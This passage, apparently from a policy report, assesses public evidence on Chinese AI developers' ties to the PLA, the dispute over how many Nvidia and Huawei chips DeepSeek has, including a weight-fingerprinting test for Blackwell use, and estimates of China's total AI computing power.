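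Contracts with a disclosed value total $535.5 million over two years, not much more than the $442 million Zhipu alone spent on research and development in 2025. Unless the secret contracts are worth much more, a leading developer has little financial reason to organise its business around the PLA, though officials could still press it to help.

The category of nontraditional vendors also depends on what companies report about themselves, and the researchers expect many of these vendors to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Moonshot would probably qualify as a nontraditional vendor despite its indirect government owners.

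Public notices leave out classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues add that a company that performs well on a public contract may later win others by private invitation. A firm could therefore disappear from the public records as it becomes more important to the PLA.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the limits on foreign access to company registers also apply to procurement documents. McFaul and colleagues lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023 and do not give the reason. They collected 1,039 notices for May to December 2023 and 1,249 for the same months of 2024. Worsening access would have lowered the 2024 figure, so the growth is probably real.

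A future fall in the count would be much harder to interpret, because the PLA might be buying less AI or publishing less about what it buys. In the second case, officials would probably hide sensitive purchases first, so the remaining notices would make military AI look more routine than it was.

Newer studies look at what the PLA asks for, which is less useful than award notices for identifying suppliers, so they don't replace the 2025 count of contract winners. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. McFaul and Bresnick's later review extends into 2026 and includes hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware.

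### The accusations against Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo, based on declassified intelligence, accused Alibaba of helping the PLA operate against targets in the United States. The memo alleged that Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities and the PLA access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, and that its employees passed on knowledge of software flaws that had not yet been fixed. Alibaba called the claims "complete nonsense", and the newspaper could not verify them.

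If the memo is right, Alibaba was at the service level or above. The allegation about software flaws is plausible but ambiguous, because Chinese rules already require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported a serious flaw in widely used software to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

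The Pentagon has accused Alibaba more formally, by putting it on the Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A version that included Alibaba appeared on February 13, 2026, but the Pentagon withdrew it within minutes. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the reason was the removal of two Chinese memory-chip makers against the wishes of White House officials, so the withdrawal did not signal doubt about Alibaba. The final list of June 8 restored the chipmakers and kept Alibaba.

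WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's client alert, sets out the legal test. A listed company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. It must also meet at least one of two further conditions:

- The Chinese military, a security body or certain other government bodies own or control it, or it is affiliated with one of them or acts as its agent.
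- It is a "military-civil fusion" contributor to China's defence industrial base.

A company can meet this test without selling anything to the PLA. O'Keeffe writes that the Pentagon could in theory use military-civil fusion to justify listing almost any Chinese company with a US presence.

The Pentagon asserts that Alibaba is affiliated with the central commission for state-owned assets and contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). Alibaba replies that it has no relationship with the commission, that every company in China must comply with the ministry's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate". It also says it holds no military certification or licence.

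Alibaba's argument is stronger on the public evidence. The ministry has a defence role, since it oversees seven universities that work closely with the PLA, but it also regulates companies that have nothing to do with the military. The grounds for the listing that Tang reports include neither the accusations in the White House memo nor any work for the PLA. The listing therefore does not show that Alibaba belongs on any of the four levels, although the Pentagon may have classified evidence that it does.

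A listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop it from trading. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign new contracts with listed companies, and from June 30, 2027, it may not buy their goods or services through other suppliers, except for components. It also may not contract with companies that share lobbyists with a listed company. Alibaba dismissed dozens of its Washington lobbyists after it was listed, according to a source cited in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

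Companies on the list could later face a more serious consequence, a ban on Americans trading their shares. WilmerHale explains that the president must report to Congress on whether these companies also belong on a Treasury list that carries such a ban. A ban could end Alibaba's New York listing and eventually its annual reports to the SEC. Outsiders would then know less about the company, though Alibaba would still have to report in Hong Kong.

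Alibaba sued in June to be removed from the list. In July a judge gave it temporary relief from the lobbying restriction (Stanciuc 2026, *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban*). On October 26 a judge granted a preliminary injunction that stops the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because of their ties to Alibaba's lobbyists. Alibaba remains on the list while its main challenge continues.

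Two rulings in other companies' cases may help Alibaba. In August the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction that blocked its listing. That month an appeals court also told a lower court to reconsider the case of the drone maker DJI, because it found merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified records did not support the Pentagon's conclusion. Until then the Pentagon had successfully defended its listings, because courts generally defer to it on such matters. If judges now want more evidence, Alibaba's case may make some of it public, although American courts can also consider classified material in private.

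The Pentagon did not add DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax to its list of Chinese military companies in June. This does not show that they do no military work, because the law covers only companies that operate in the United States. The Pentagon has listed Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom, which are all investors in DeepSeek.

### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The Commerce Department put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that they were advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

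US officials can add an organisation to the Entity List if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They do not have to publish those facts, and in Zhipu's case they did not. The designation shows that several US agencies found the evidence sufficient, but outsiders cannot tell whether that evidence concerned a contract, a research partnership or the general usefulness of Zhipu's models.

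Public evidence about Zhipu has grown since then. In October 2024 the PLA sought to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where it could adapt them for local use. That would put Zhipu at the download or contractor level. Zhipu began at Tsinghua University, which still owns part of the company. Tsinghua won seven of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted, including one for software to generate virtual targets for drones. But Tsinghua is a large university, and its contracts do not show that Zhipu did any of the work.

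*Bloomberg* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German summary of a Bloomberg News report, adds that four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, links to Chinese intelligence. The report is about the founders' research, so it is better evidence of their connections than of what Zhipu sells.

The most specific allegation is in Annex A of the House committees' November 2026 report. According to IANS, the committees say people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, and they have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and Zhipu.

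The annex is less than a page long and does not describe what the visitors discussed. They may have come to buy technical help or commission a system, but they could also have come to watch a demonstration, recruit staff or check the company's security. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress the visits. Their report also has a classified annex, which may contain better evidence.

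The visits are still more suggestive than even many tenders that name GLM. A military unit can download an open model without visiting its developer, so repeated visits suggest that the bureau wanted something else. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee also offer a possible motive for a cyber unit to get to know Zhipu's developers. They report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's newest model the most capable in cyber operations of any open-weight model yet released.

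Direct contact between Zhipu and the bureau is fairly likely on the public evidence, but its purpose is unknown. If the visits led to paid support, Zhipu would be at the service level, but if its engineers adapted a model for the bureau, they were doing custom work for the military.

### Moonshot and MiniMax

Moonshot does not appear to face a comparable accusation. IANS also describes its one documented link to the PLA, a request for comments from May 2026, which is an early step in a purchase. The PLA wanted to run DeepSeek's models, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network without internet access to develop software and AI agents.

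This puts Moonshot and MiniMax at the download or contractor level for now. American officials have paid them less attention than DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which may partly explain why there is so little public evidence.

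## The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

Outsiders have tried harder to count DeepSeek's chips than those of any other Chinese developer, and they still disagree. DeepSeek wrote in December 2024 that it had trained a model on 2,048 chips. A month later, an American executive said DeepSeek had 50,000. Both could be true, because the first number covers one training run and the second covers all the chips DeepSeek could use. Since late 2025, the argument has focused more on whether DeepSeek has Nvidia's Blackwell chips than on the total. Exporters need an American licence to send Blackwell chips to China, and nobody is known to have received one.

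### The counts from 2021 to 2025

The oldest chips are the least disputed. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021. American rules did not yet restrict such sales, so High-Flyer had no reason to hide the purchase, and its engineers later published a paper on how they had connected the chips. Liang's acquaintances saw the buying as a quirk, according to Fortune (2025), which cites the Financial Times. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e, so the 10,000 chips equal a little over 3,000 H100e.

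The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips to train V3, the model on which it later built R1. DeepSeek had an interest in reporting modest hardware, both to avoid trouble over export controls and to show off its engineers' efficiency. But it did not claim that these were its only chips.

On January 23, 2025, Alexandr Wang told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips, which it couldn't talk about because of export controls. He gave no source for the number. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to American developers and worked for the US military. He had just taken out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

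It may have come from Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. In late 2024 Patel had guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100, but also the H800 and the much slower H20, both of which Nvidia designed for legal sale in China. Anyone who took "Hopper" to mean "H100" would have greatly exaggerated both DeepSeek's computing power and its law-breaking.

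Patel and his colleagues published a fuller estimate on January 31, 2025. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that it had ordered many more H20s. If H20s made up the other 30,000, the conversion to H100-equivalents is:

10,000 H800s + 10,000 H100s + (30,000 H20s × 0.15) = 24,500 H100e

SemiAnalysis's estimate is about half of what Wang's claim implies. The firm keeps most of its supply-chain data for paying customers, so outsiders can't check how it reached the figure, and a striking estimate helps it win subscribers. The public evidence is thin, and includes job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips.

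The 10,000 H100s are the part of the estimate that is hardest to reconcile with US export controls. The United States restricted the H100 before Nvidia had sold many, so DeepSeek could hardly have built up such a stock in China lawfully. But it could have used H100s abroad, and Patel and colleagues write that the chips were in more than one place.

In March 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that over one day at the end of February it had served all its V3 and R1 users with an average of about 1,800 H800s and a peak of about 2,200. It published these figures to show how cheaply it could run its models. They are somewhat hard to reconcile with a stock of 30,000 H20s, because the H20 is well suited to running models and DeepSeek would have had little reason to use only H800s. The H20s may still have been on order, or High-Flyer may have had them.

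In June 2025 the State Department official who accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military also told Reuters that the company had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. Nvidia replied that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Days later The Information reported that High-Flyer had bought 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. These figures match SemiAnalysis's estimate so closely that they probably have the same origin. Three sources had now given the figure of 50,000, but outsiders had little reason to treat them as independent evidence.

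Nvidia knows more than most about who bought its chips, but it loses track of them once a dealer resells them. It also had billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake and wanted to persuade Washington that the existing export controls worked. Some of its private records later supported its account of the H800s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, quoted them in a January 2026 letter. In the records, Nvidia credits R1's performance to a joint effort to fit the software to the H800. The records are better evidence than Nvidia's press statements because they weren't written to persuade the public, but they don't show whether DeepSeek also had H100s.

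The last of the Hopper-era figures appeared in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1 from V3 on 512 H800s, after first experimenting with a smaller model on A100s. The journal's reviewers could question the method but had no way to inspect a data centre.

### How V3 could cost $5.6 million

DeepSeek's most famous number is a cost. The engineers counted the hours that each chip spent on V3 and multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

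2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Many people took this figure for the whole cost of developing a leading model, and in January 2025 Nvidia's market value fell by about $589 billion in a day. Patel and colleagues countered that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That estimate covers all the servers DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use, including chips for trading, whereas the smaller figure is what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training.

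The number of chip-hours doesn't reveal the size of the fleet either, because a large fleet can do the same work faster:

Running time = chip-hours ÷ number of chips

Training V3 would take 1,361 hours, or about 57 days, on 2,048 chips, and in theory about 56 hours on 50,000. In practice, a run that large would lose a good deal of time to moving data between chips and recovering from failures, and few developers would stop all their other work for it. But the cost would be nearly the same, so DeepSeek's published figure is compatible with a fleet of either size.

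DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 is probably accurate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for the computing needed for training to V3's size and roughly its reported amount of data, and arrives at about 2.5 million. This estimate would not reveal a failed run or extra data that DeepSeek did not report, but it makes it unlikely that V3's final run needed ten times as much computing as reported.

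DeepSeek's engineers say openly that the cost excludes earlier research and experiments. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model. If that was true of V3, the whole project took about 14 million chip-hours or more. That would have kept 2,048 H800s busy for over nine months, longer than the time between the releases of V2 and V3. This is a good reason not to treat 2,048 as DeepSeek's total chip count, but it doesn't prove that the company had a hidden stock of chips, because it could have run many of the smaller experiments on its old A100s.

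Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left computing figures out of the original R1 paper to avoid revealing how many chips it had. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that R1 cost $294,000, or about 147,000 chip-hours at the same hourly price, on top of the cost of V3. This figure doesn't reveal the number of chips either, because 512 chips could do that much work in 12 days and 50,000 could do it in about three hours.

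### The Blackwell allegations

On December 10, 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The report was based on six unnamed sources and put the number of chips at "several thousand", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes how the smuggling allegedly worked. The chips first went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, got the parts through customs under false descriptions and rebuilt them in China. They preferred small servers with eight chips each. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*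 (2025) adds that the dealers waited until the server equipment makers had finished their inspections.

Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such an operation and that the idea seemed "far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Later research has made the idea look less far-fetched. SemiAnalysis now believes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). But that estimate covers the whole country and doesn't show who has the chips.

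The US government made the accusation itself in February 2026, through a senior official who spoke anonymously. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwell chips, that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of them before release. Deccan Herald's version of the story reports that the official declined to say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls".

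The official's claim agrees with The Information's but may not independently confirm it, because the six unnamed people could have included American officials or heard the story from them. The official also had a policy to defend, since a prominent case of smuggling strengthens the argument for tighter rules. But the claim was unusually specific. It named a region and predicted how DeepSeek would behave, so the government risked embarrassment if it was wrong.

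### Huawei and the release of V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24, 2026, in a large Pro version and a smaller one called Flash. DeepSeek said that Pro beat every other open model in general knowledge and trailed only Google's Gemini, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips* (2026). The announcement drew attention to Huawei, which had worked closely with DeepSeek to adapt V4 to its Ascend chips. *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026) contrasts this collaboration with DeepSeek's earlier reliance on Nvidia.

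Developers often give chipmakers a new model early so their engineers can make it run well on their chips. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reports that DeepSeek gave early access to V4 to Chinese chipmakers but not to Nvidia or AMD, the other large American designer. A sceptic could suspect DeepSeek of keeping V4 away from the people most likely to recognise traces of Blackwell. It could also have been doing Huawei a favour, which Beijing would have liked. There is no public evidence to decide between these explanations.

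A model adapted to run on Huawei chips may have been trained entirely on other chips. Training has several stages. The first, pre-training, takes the most computing, because the model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-training then improves the model's behaviour, largely by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. Cunningham writes that Reuters later reported that some of V4's training used Huawei's Ascend chips, but that Huawei did not specify a stage in its own statement.

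Post-training is the better guess. Much of it is running the model, which Huawei's chips do fairly well. Pre-training is harder for them, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results and one slow machine can hold up all the others. DeepSeek's reported failure to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025 also supports this guess. Huawei's 950DT, which is better suited to DeepSeek's training methods than the older 910C, was not due until late 2026, months after V4 came out.

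All three parties gained from the publicity. Huawei wanted customers, the government wanted proof that China could do without American chips, and DeepSeek, under suspicion over Blackwell chips, had good reason to talk about different hardware. These motives do not make the announcement false, but DeepSeek had no reason to correct anyone who took it to mean more than it did.

### The leaked investor meeting

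In July 2026 a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors in DeepSeek's first funding round began to circulate on the Chinese internet. In it, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been "allocated" about 16,000 Huawei accelerators (AI chips), which he equated to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, says its translation comes from an unofficial recording. The bilingual version from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, uses a text that a Chinese outlet compiled from over three hours of discussion and lightly edited. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) gives the length of the recording as 3 hours and 44 minutes. Bloomberg had not verified the posts when it reported on them, according to Fortune (2026).

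Most of the transcript is probably genuine. Liang suspended a very large fundraising round partly out of annoyance at the leak, and specialist analyses such as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* have relied on the transcript to work out what he wants. Some of the content is also awkward for DeepSeek. Fortune notes that Chinese media picked up Liang's remarks about relying on Nvidia chips, and a forger trying to flatter the company or Beijing would have left those out. The exact numbers are less reliable than the general message, because a single misheard or badly edited word could change them.

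The claim that 16,000 Huawei chips equal 4,000 Nvidia chips is easier to test. Cunningham compared Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, a leading Blackwell chip, and found that the ratio varies greatly with the work:

| Basis of comparison | Huawei chips per Nvidia chip | What 16,000 Huawei chips equal |
|---|---|---|
| Liang's reported figure | 4 | 4,000 |
| Memory | about 2 | about 8,000 |
| Running a model for users | 2.9–3.3 | about 4,800–5,500 |
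| Raw arithmetic speed | about 5 | about 3,200 |
| Training a leading model | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for running models but greatly overstates the Huawei chips' value for training them. An outsider who counted these chips as 4,000 Blackwells when estimating DeepSeek's training capacity would credit them with at least twice what they could contribute.

Cunningham also estimates that such a fleet could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day running only V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion running mostly V4 Flash. DeepSeek's paying customers probably use between 3 and 10 trillion a day. The Huawei chips could therefore handle most of DeepSeek's daily service and much of its post-training, leaving its Nvidia chips free for pre-training.

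The transcript has not led to an agreed total for DeepSeek's chips. Beliūnas describes a fleet of 20,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip). If that number includes the 16,000 Huawei chips, DeepSeek has only about 4,000 others, far fewer than SemiAnalysis estimated. If it counts only Nvidia chips, it is close to SemiAnalysis's combined figure for H100s and H800s.

The word "allocated" may matter more than the number. It suggests that DeepSeek could not order as many Huawei chips as it could pay for, and that someone else decided its share. That could have been Huawei, which had more willing buyers than chips. Nvidia also rations its best chips when they are scarce, so rationing alone does not show that the state controls a customer. But Chinese officials may well influence how Huawei divides its output. If they do, they could reward DeepSeek with more chips or threaten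 it with fewer, and its shareholder register would not show that influence.

One remark in the transcript is evidence against a state program. When an investor asked whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Liang answered that DeepSeek had to earn money because "the government won't give me a single cent". He had reason to exaggerate, since investors like to hear about revenue, and a state fund bought shares in the same round. But it would be strange to tell investors this if the government was supplying the chips for free, so DeepSeek most likely paid for its allocation.

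### The traces in V4's weights

The best evidence on the Blackwell allegations comes from DeepSeek's own published files. On November 12, 2026, Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, in which Will DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, examined model weights from several Chinese developers. He concluded that DeepSeek had started both versions of V4 on Blackwell chips.

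The method uses the random numbers that fill a model before training. A chip divides the work of generating them among its cores, so chips with different core counts arrange the same random sequence differently. Training changes the values but doesn't completely erase the original pattern. DePue recovered traces of it and searched for the starting number and chip layout that would reproduce them. V4 Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, Nvidia's B200 or B300, and V4 Pro matched one with 152, the GB200 or GB300. V3 matched the Hopper generation, which DeepSeek had said it used.

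Someone who tries enough combinations will find a match by luck. DePue's search covered about 6 trillion, and he calculated that the best lucky match should be about 8 standard deviations above random noise. For every model he attributes to Blackwell, the strongest match was at least 49 standard deviations above the noise. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The only alternative to Blackwell he identified was specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted. He ruled that out for Flash and considered it very unlikely for Pro.

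The weights are public, so anyone can repeat the search without trusting DePue, an unnamed official or DeepSeek. None of the earlier evidence could be checked this way. The result also makes the official's account of February 2026 more credible, at least on the type of chip. If DeepSeek did try to remove the traces, it did not remove all of them.

The match identifies the chip that created the starting values. DeepSeek could have created them on one machine and trained the model on others, though there is no obvious reason to do so. Post-training on Huawei chips would not have removed the pattern. The simplest account that fits all the evidence is that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Blackwells, did some later training on Huawei chips, and uses many Huawei chips to serve customers.

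Unemployment Labs also estimates the number of Blackwells. It works out the total computing from each model's size and training data, then assumes that the chips ran at 35 per cent of their top speed for a few months. This gives 1,000 to 1,500 chips for Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for Pro. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which includes the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The full range for Pro is 750 to 6,000, however, because more chips could have done the same work in less time. The central figures total 3,000 to 4,000, which fits The Information's "several thousand".

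The smuggling story fits GB200s and GB300s less well than B200s and B300s. The dealers supposedly preferred eight-chip servers, which B200s and B300s usually come in. GB200s and GB300s usually come in racks of 72, which are much harder to take apart and slip through customs. DeepSeek may have trained Pro on hardware that arrived by another route or never entered China. Such racks have reached China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a GB300 rack at a data centre linked to Huang. The newspaper calls her a suspected spy for Beijing, but no known evidence connects the rack to DeepSeek.

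A model's weights don't show whether it was trained on chips in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia, but the location determines whether anyone broke the law. If DeepSeek rented its Blackwells abroad before the November rule on remote access, it may have done nothing illegal. The case for smuggling still depends on six unnamed people and one unnamed official. Their account is more believable now that they appear to have been right about which chips DeepSeek used, but perhaps only the US government knows whether they were right about where the chips were.

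### Why the argument continues

DeepSeek can't easily end the dispute. If it has smuggled chips, admitting it would give American prosecutors a case against its suppliers and the Commerce Department grounds for sanctions. If it has none, a denial would convince few people, and a full inventory would show rivals and American officials what it lacks. Its silence is therefore poor evidence of guilt, although Wang treated it almost as confirmation.

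American officials have their own reasons for saying little. If the claim about Inner Mongolia came from an informant or an intercepted message, publishing the proof could expose the source and would teach DeepSeek what to hide next time. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust officials who won't show their evidence and want public support for export controls.

People also use "DeepSeek's chips" to mean at least three things: chips that DeepSeek owns, chips that it rents, and chips that it shares with High-Flyer. Patel and colleagues count the chips DeepSeek has "access to", including those High-Flyer uses for trading. Their count is a sensible measure of what DeepSeek could train in an emergency, but a bad measure of what it ordinarily trains with. It also can't be used to determine who broke the law if some of the chips were illegal.

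The estimates also go out of date. The figure of 50,000 Hoppers describes DeepSeek's fleet as of early 2025 at the latest, but people still quote it as current. DeepSeek has since raised about $15.8 billion in a single round. Unemployment Labs puts the price of an installed Blackwell at about $70,000, so a tenth of the round would pay for more than 22,000 of them if DeepSeek could find a seller.

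A prospectus for a Shanghai listing could narrow the range of estimates even if it named no chips. Servers worth $1.6 billion would be easy to distinguish from a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which probably cost well under $100 million. If High-Flyer owns most of the hardware, the relevant figure would be DeepSeek's payments to High-Flyer. Until a prospectus is published, outsiders can judge the claims only by the kind of evidence behind them.

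| Claim | Kind of evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 | Public statements about a legal purchase | Almost certain |
| V3's final training took 2.788 million H800-hours | DeepSeek's own paper, which an outside calculation supports | Very likely |
| DeepSeek had only 2,048 H800s | A misreading of the same paper | Very unlikely |
| DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s | One executive's remark, without a source | Unlikely |
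| DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 mixed Hopper chips | Private supply-chain research by Patel and colleagues | Plausible, with the H20s least certain |
| DeepSeek started V4 on Blackwell chips | Public weights and a test by Unemployment Labs that others can repeat | Very likely |
| Those Blackwells were in China | Unnamed sources and an unnamed US official | More likely than not |
| DeepSeek received about 16,000 Huawei chips | An unconfirmed transcript | Likely, though the number may be wrong |
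| DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips | Publicity about V4's adaptation to Huawei hardware | Unlikely |

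## Estimating the computing power available to Chinese companies

Chips are easier to count for China as a whole than for DeepSeek. Nvidia and its rivals report their sales, customs offices record shipments, and prosecutors describe smuggling schemes, often without learning which developer got the hardware. The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written by Aqib Zakaria in 2026. He estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. He says he would be shocked if the central figure were precise.

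### Counting the chips

Zakaria adds up four sources of computing power:

Total = legal imports + smuggled chips + Chinese-made chips + chips rented abroad

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts, through Epoch AI's data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Press reports, a criminal case and a simulation |
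| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Reports on individual data centres and a simulation |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because almost every A800, H800 and H20 that Nvidia sold went to a Chinese buyer. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which provide only as much computing power as 224,000 H100s. The count of older A100s is less certain because Nvidia sold them worldwide, so Zakaria had to estimate China's share. The total leaves out the H200s that the United States approved in 2026.

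Huawei chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power from Chinese chips. The number of chips is more certain than the performance of each one. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, based on its specifications. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by DeepSeek that put it at about 0.6. Using that figure would lower the total by roughly 110,000 H100e. The paper also reports that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024.

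For smuggled chips, Zakaria started with an estimate of 140,000 for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2025, he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain input many thousands of times and records the spread of results. His estimate was 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Further cases could raise the estimate again.

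The rental figure is the weakest of the four because part of the million is a guess. Zakaria gave each known overseas site a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the result to allow for sites that nobody has reported.

ChinaTalk's overall range runs from the sum of the four estimates' low ends to the sum of their high ends. If Zakaria's assumptions are sound, this range is probably wider than it needs to be, because the true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction.

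A more serious problem is that outsiders have the least reliable figures for smuggled and rented chips, which make up just over half of the total. These are mostly Nvidia's better chips, which are the most useful for training a leading model and so would matter most in a race.

Two countries with the same total computing power could also differ greatly in what they can train. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. The first has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best. The second has about 7 million chips, including only 50,000 of the best, and it can't train the next generation of models because weak chips spend too much time waiting for data from memory and from one another. China is closer to the second country, at least for the chips on its own soil.

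### Working backwards from the workload

The day after Zakaria's article appeared, his colleague Nick Corvino published a companion piece, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* A Demand-Side Analysis. Corvino asked how many chips China would need to do the AI work it apparently does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Running models for users, including chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds and surveillance, would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
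2. Chips that serve users are idle at night and between requests. If they work 55 per cent of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training uses about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent of capacity, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs another 128,000.
4. Together these make about 558,000. Corvino assumes that only 20 per cent of China's whole stock is working at any moment, since other chips are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

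This is almost exactly Zakaria's figure, and the two did not compare numbers until both had finished. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because Corvino's last step assumes that 20 per cent of the stock is at work and so multiplies the preceding result by five. Corvino took the 20 per cent from conversations and from the range that other people use. With 30 per cent at work, the answer would be 1.9 million, and with 10 per cent, 5.6 million. Almost any result between 2 and 5 million would have looked like support for Zakaria.

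The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20 per cent as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment, so the calculation should divide only the number of chips in use by 0.2. Averaged over a year, training would occupy about 34,000 H100e. Adding the 237,000 that serve users gives 271,000, and dividing that by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half of the published estimate.

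The two estimates don't cover quite the same chips either. Corvino's final figure is for chips that China has bought, but more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented. Corvino's figure is most comparable to the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counts inside China.

Many of the inputs are also rough. Corvino estimated Chinese business use at 40 per cent of the American level, which he derived partly from OpenAI's disclosures about its largest customers. He is least confident in his estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military-related and industrial uses. He estimated training use by scaling up from the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for V3, which he raised by half in case the company had under-reported them.

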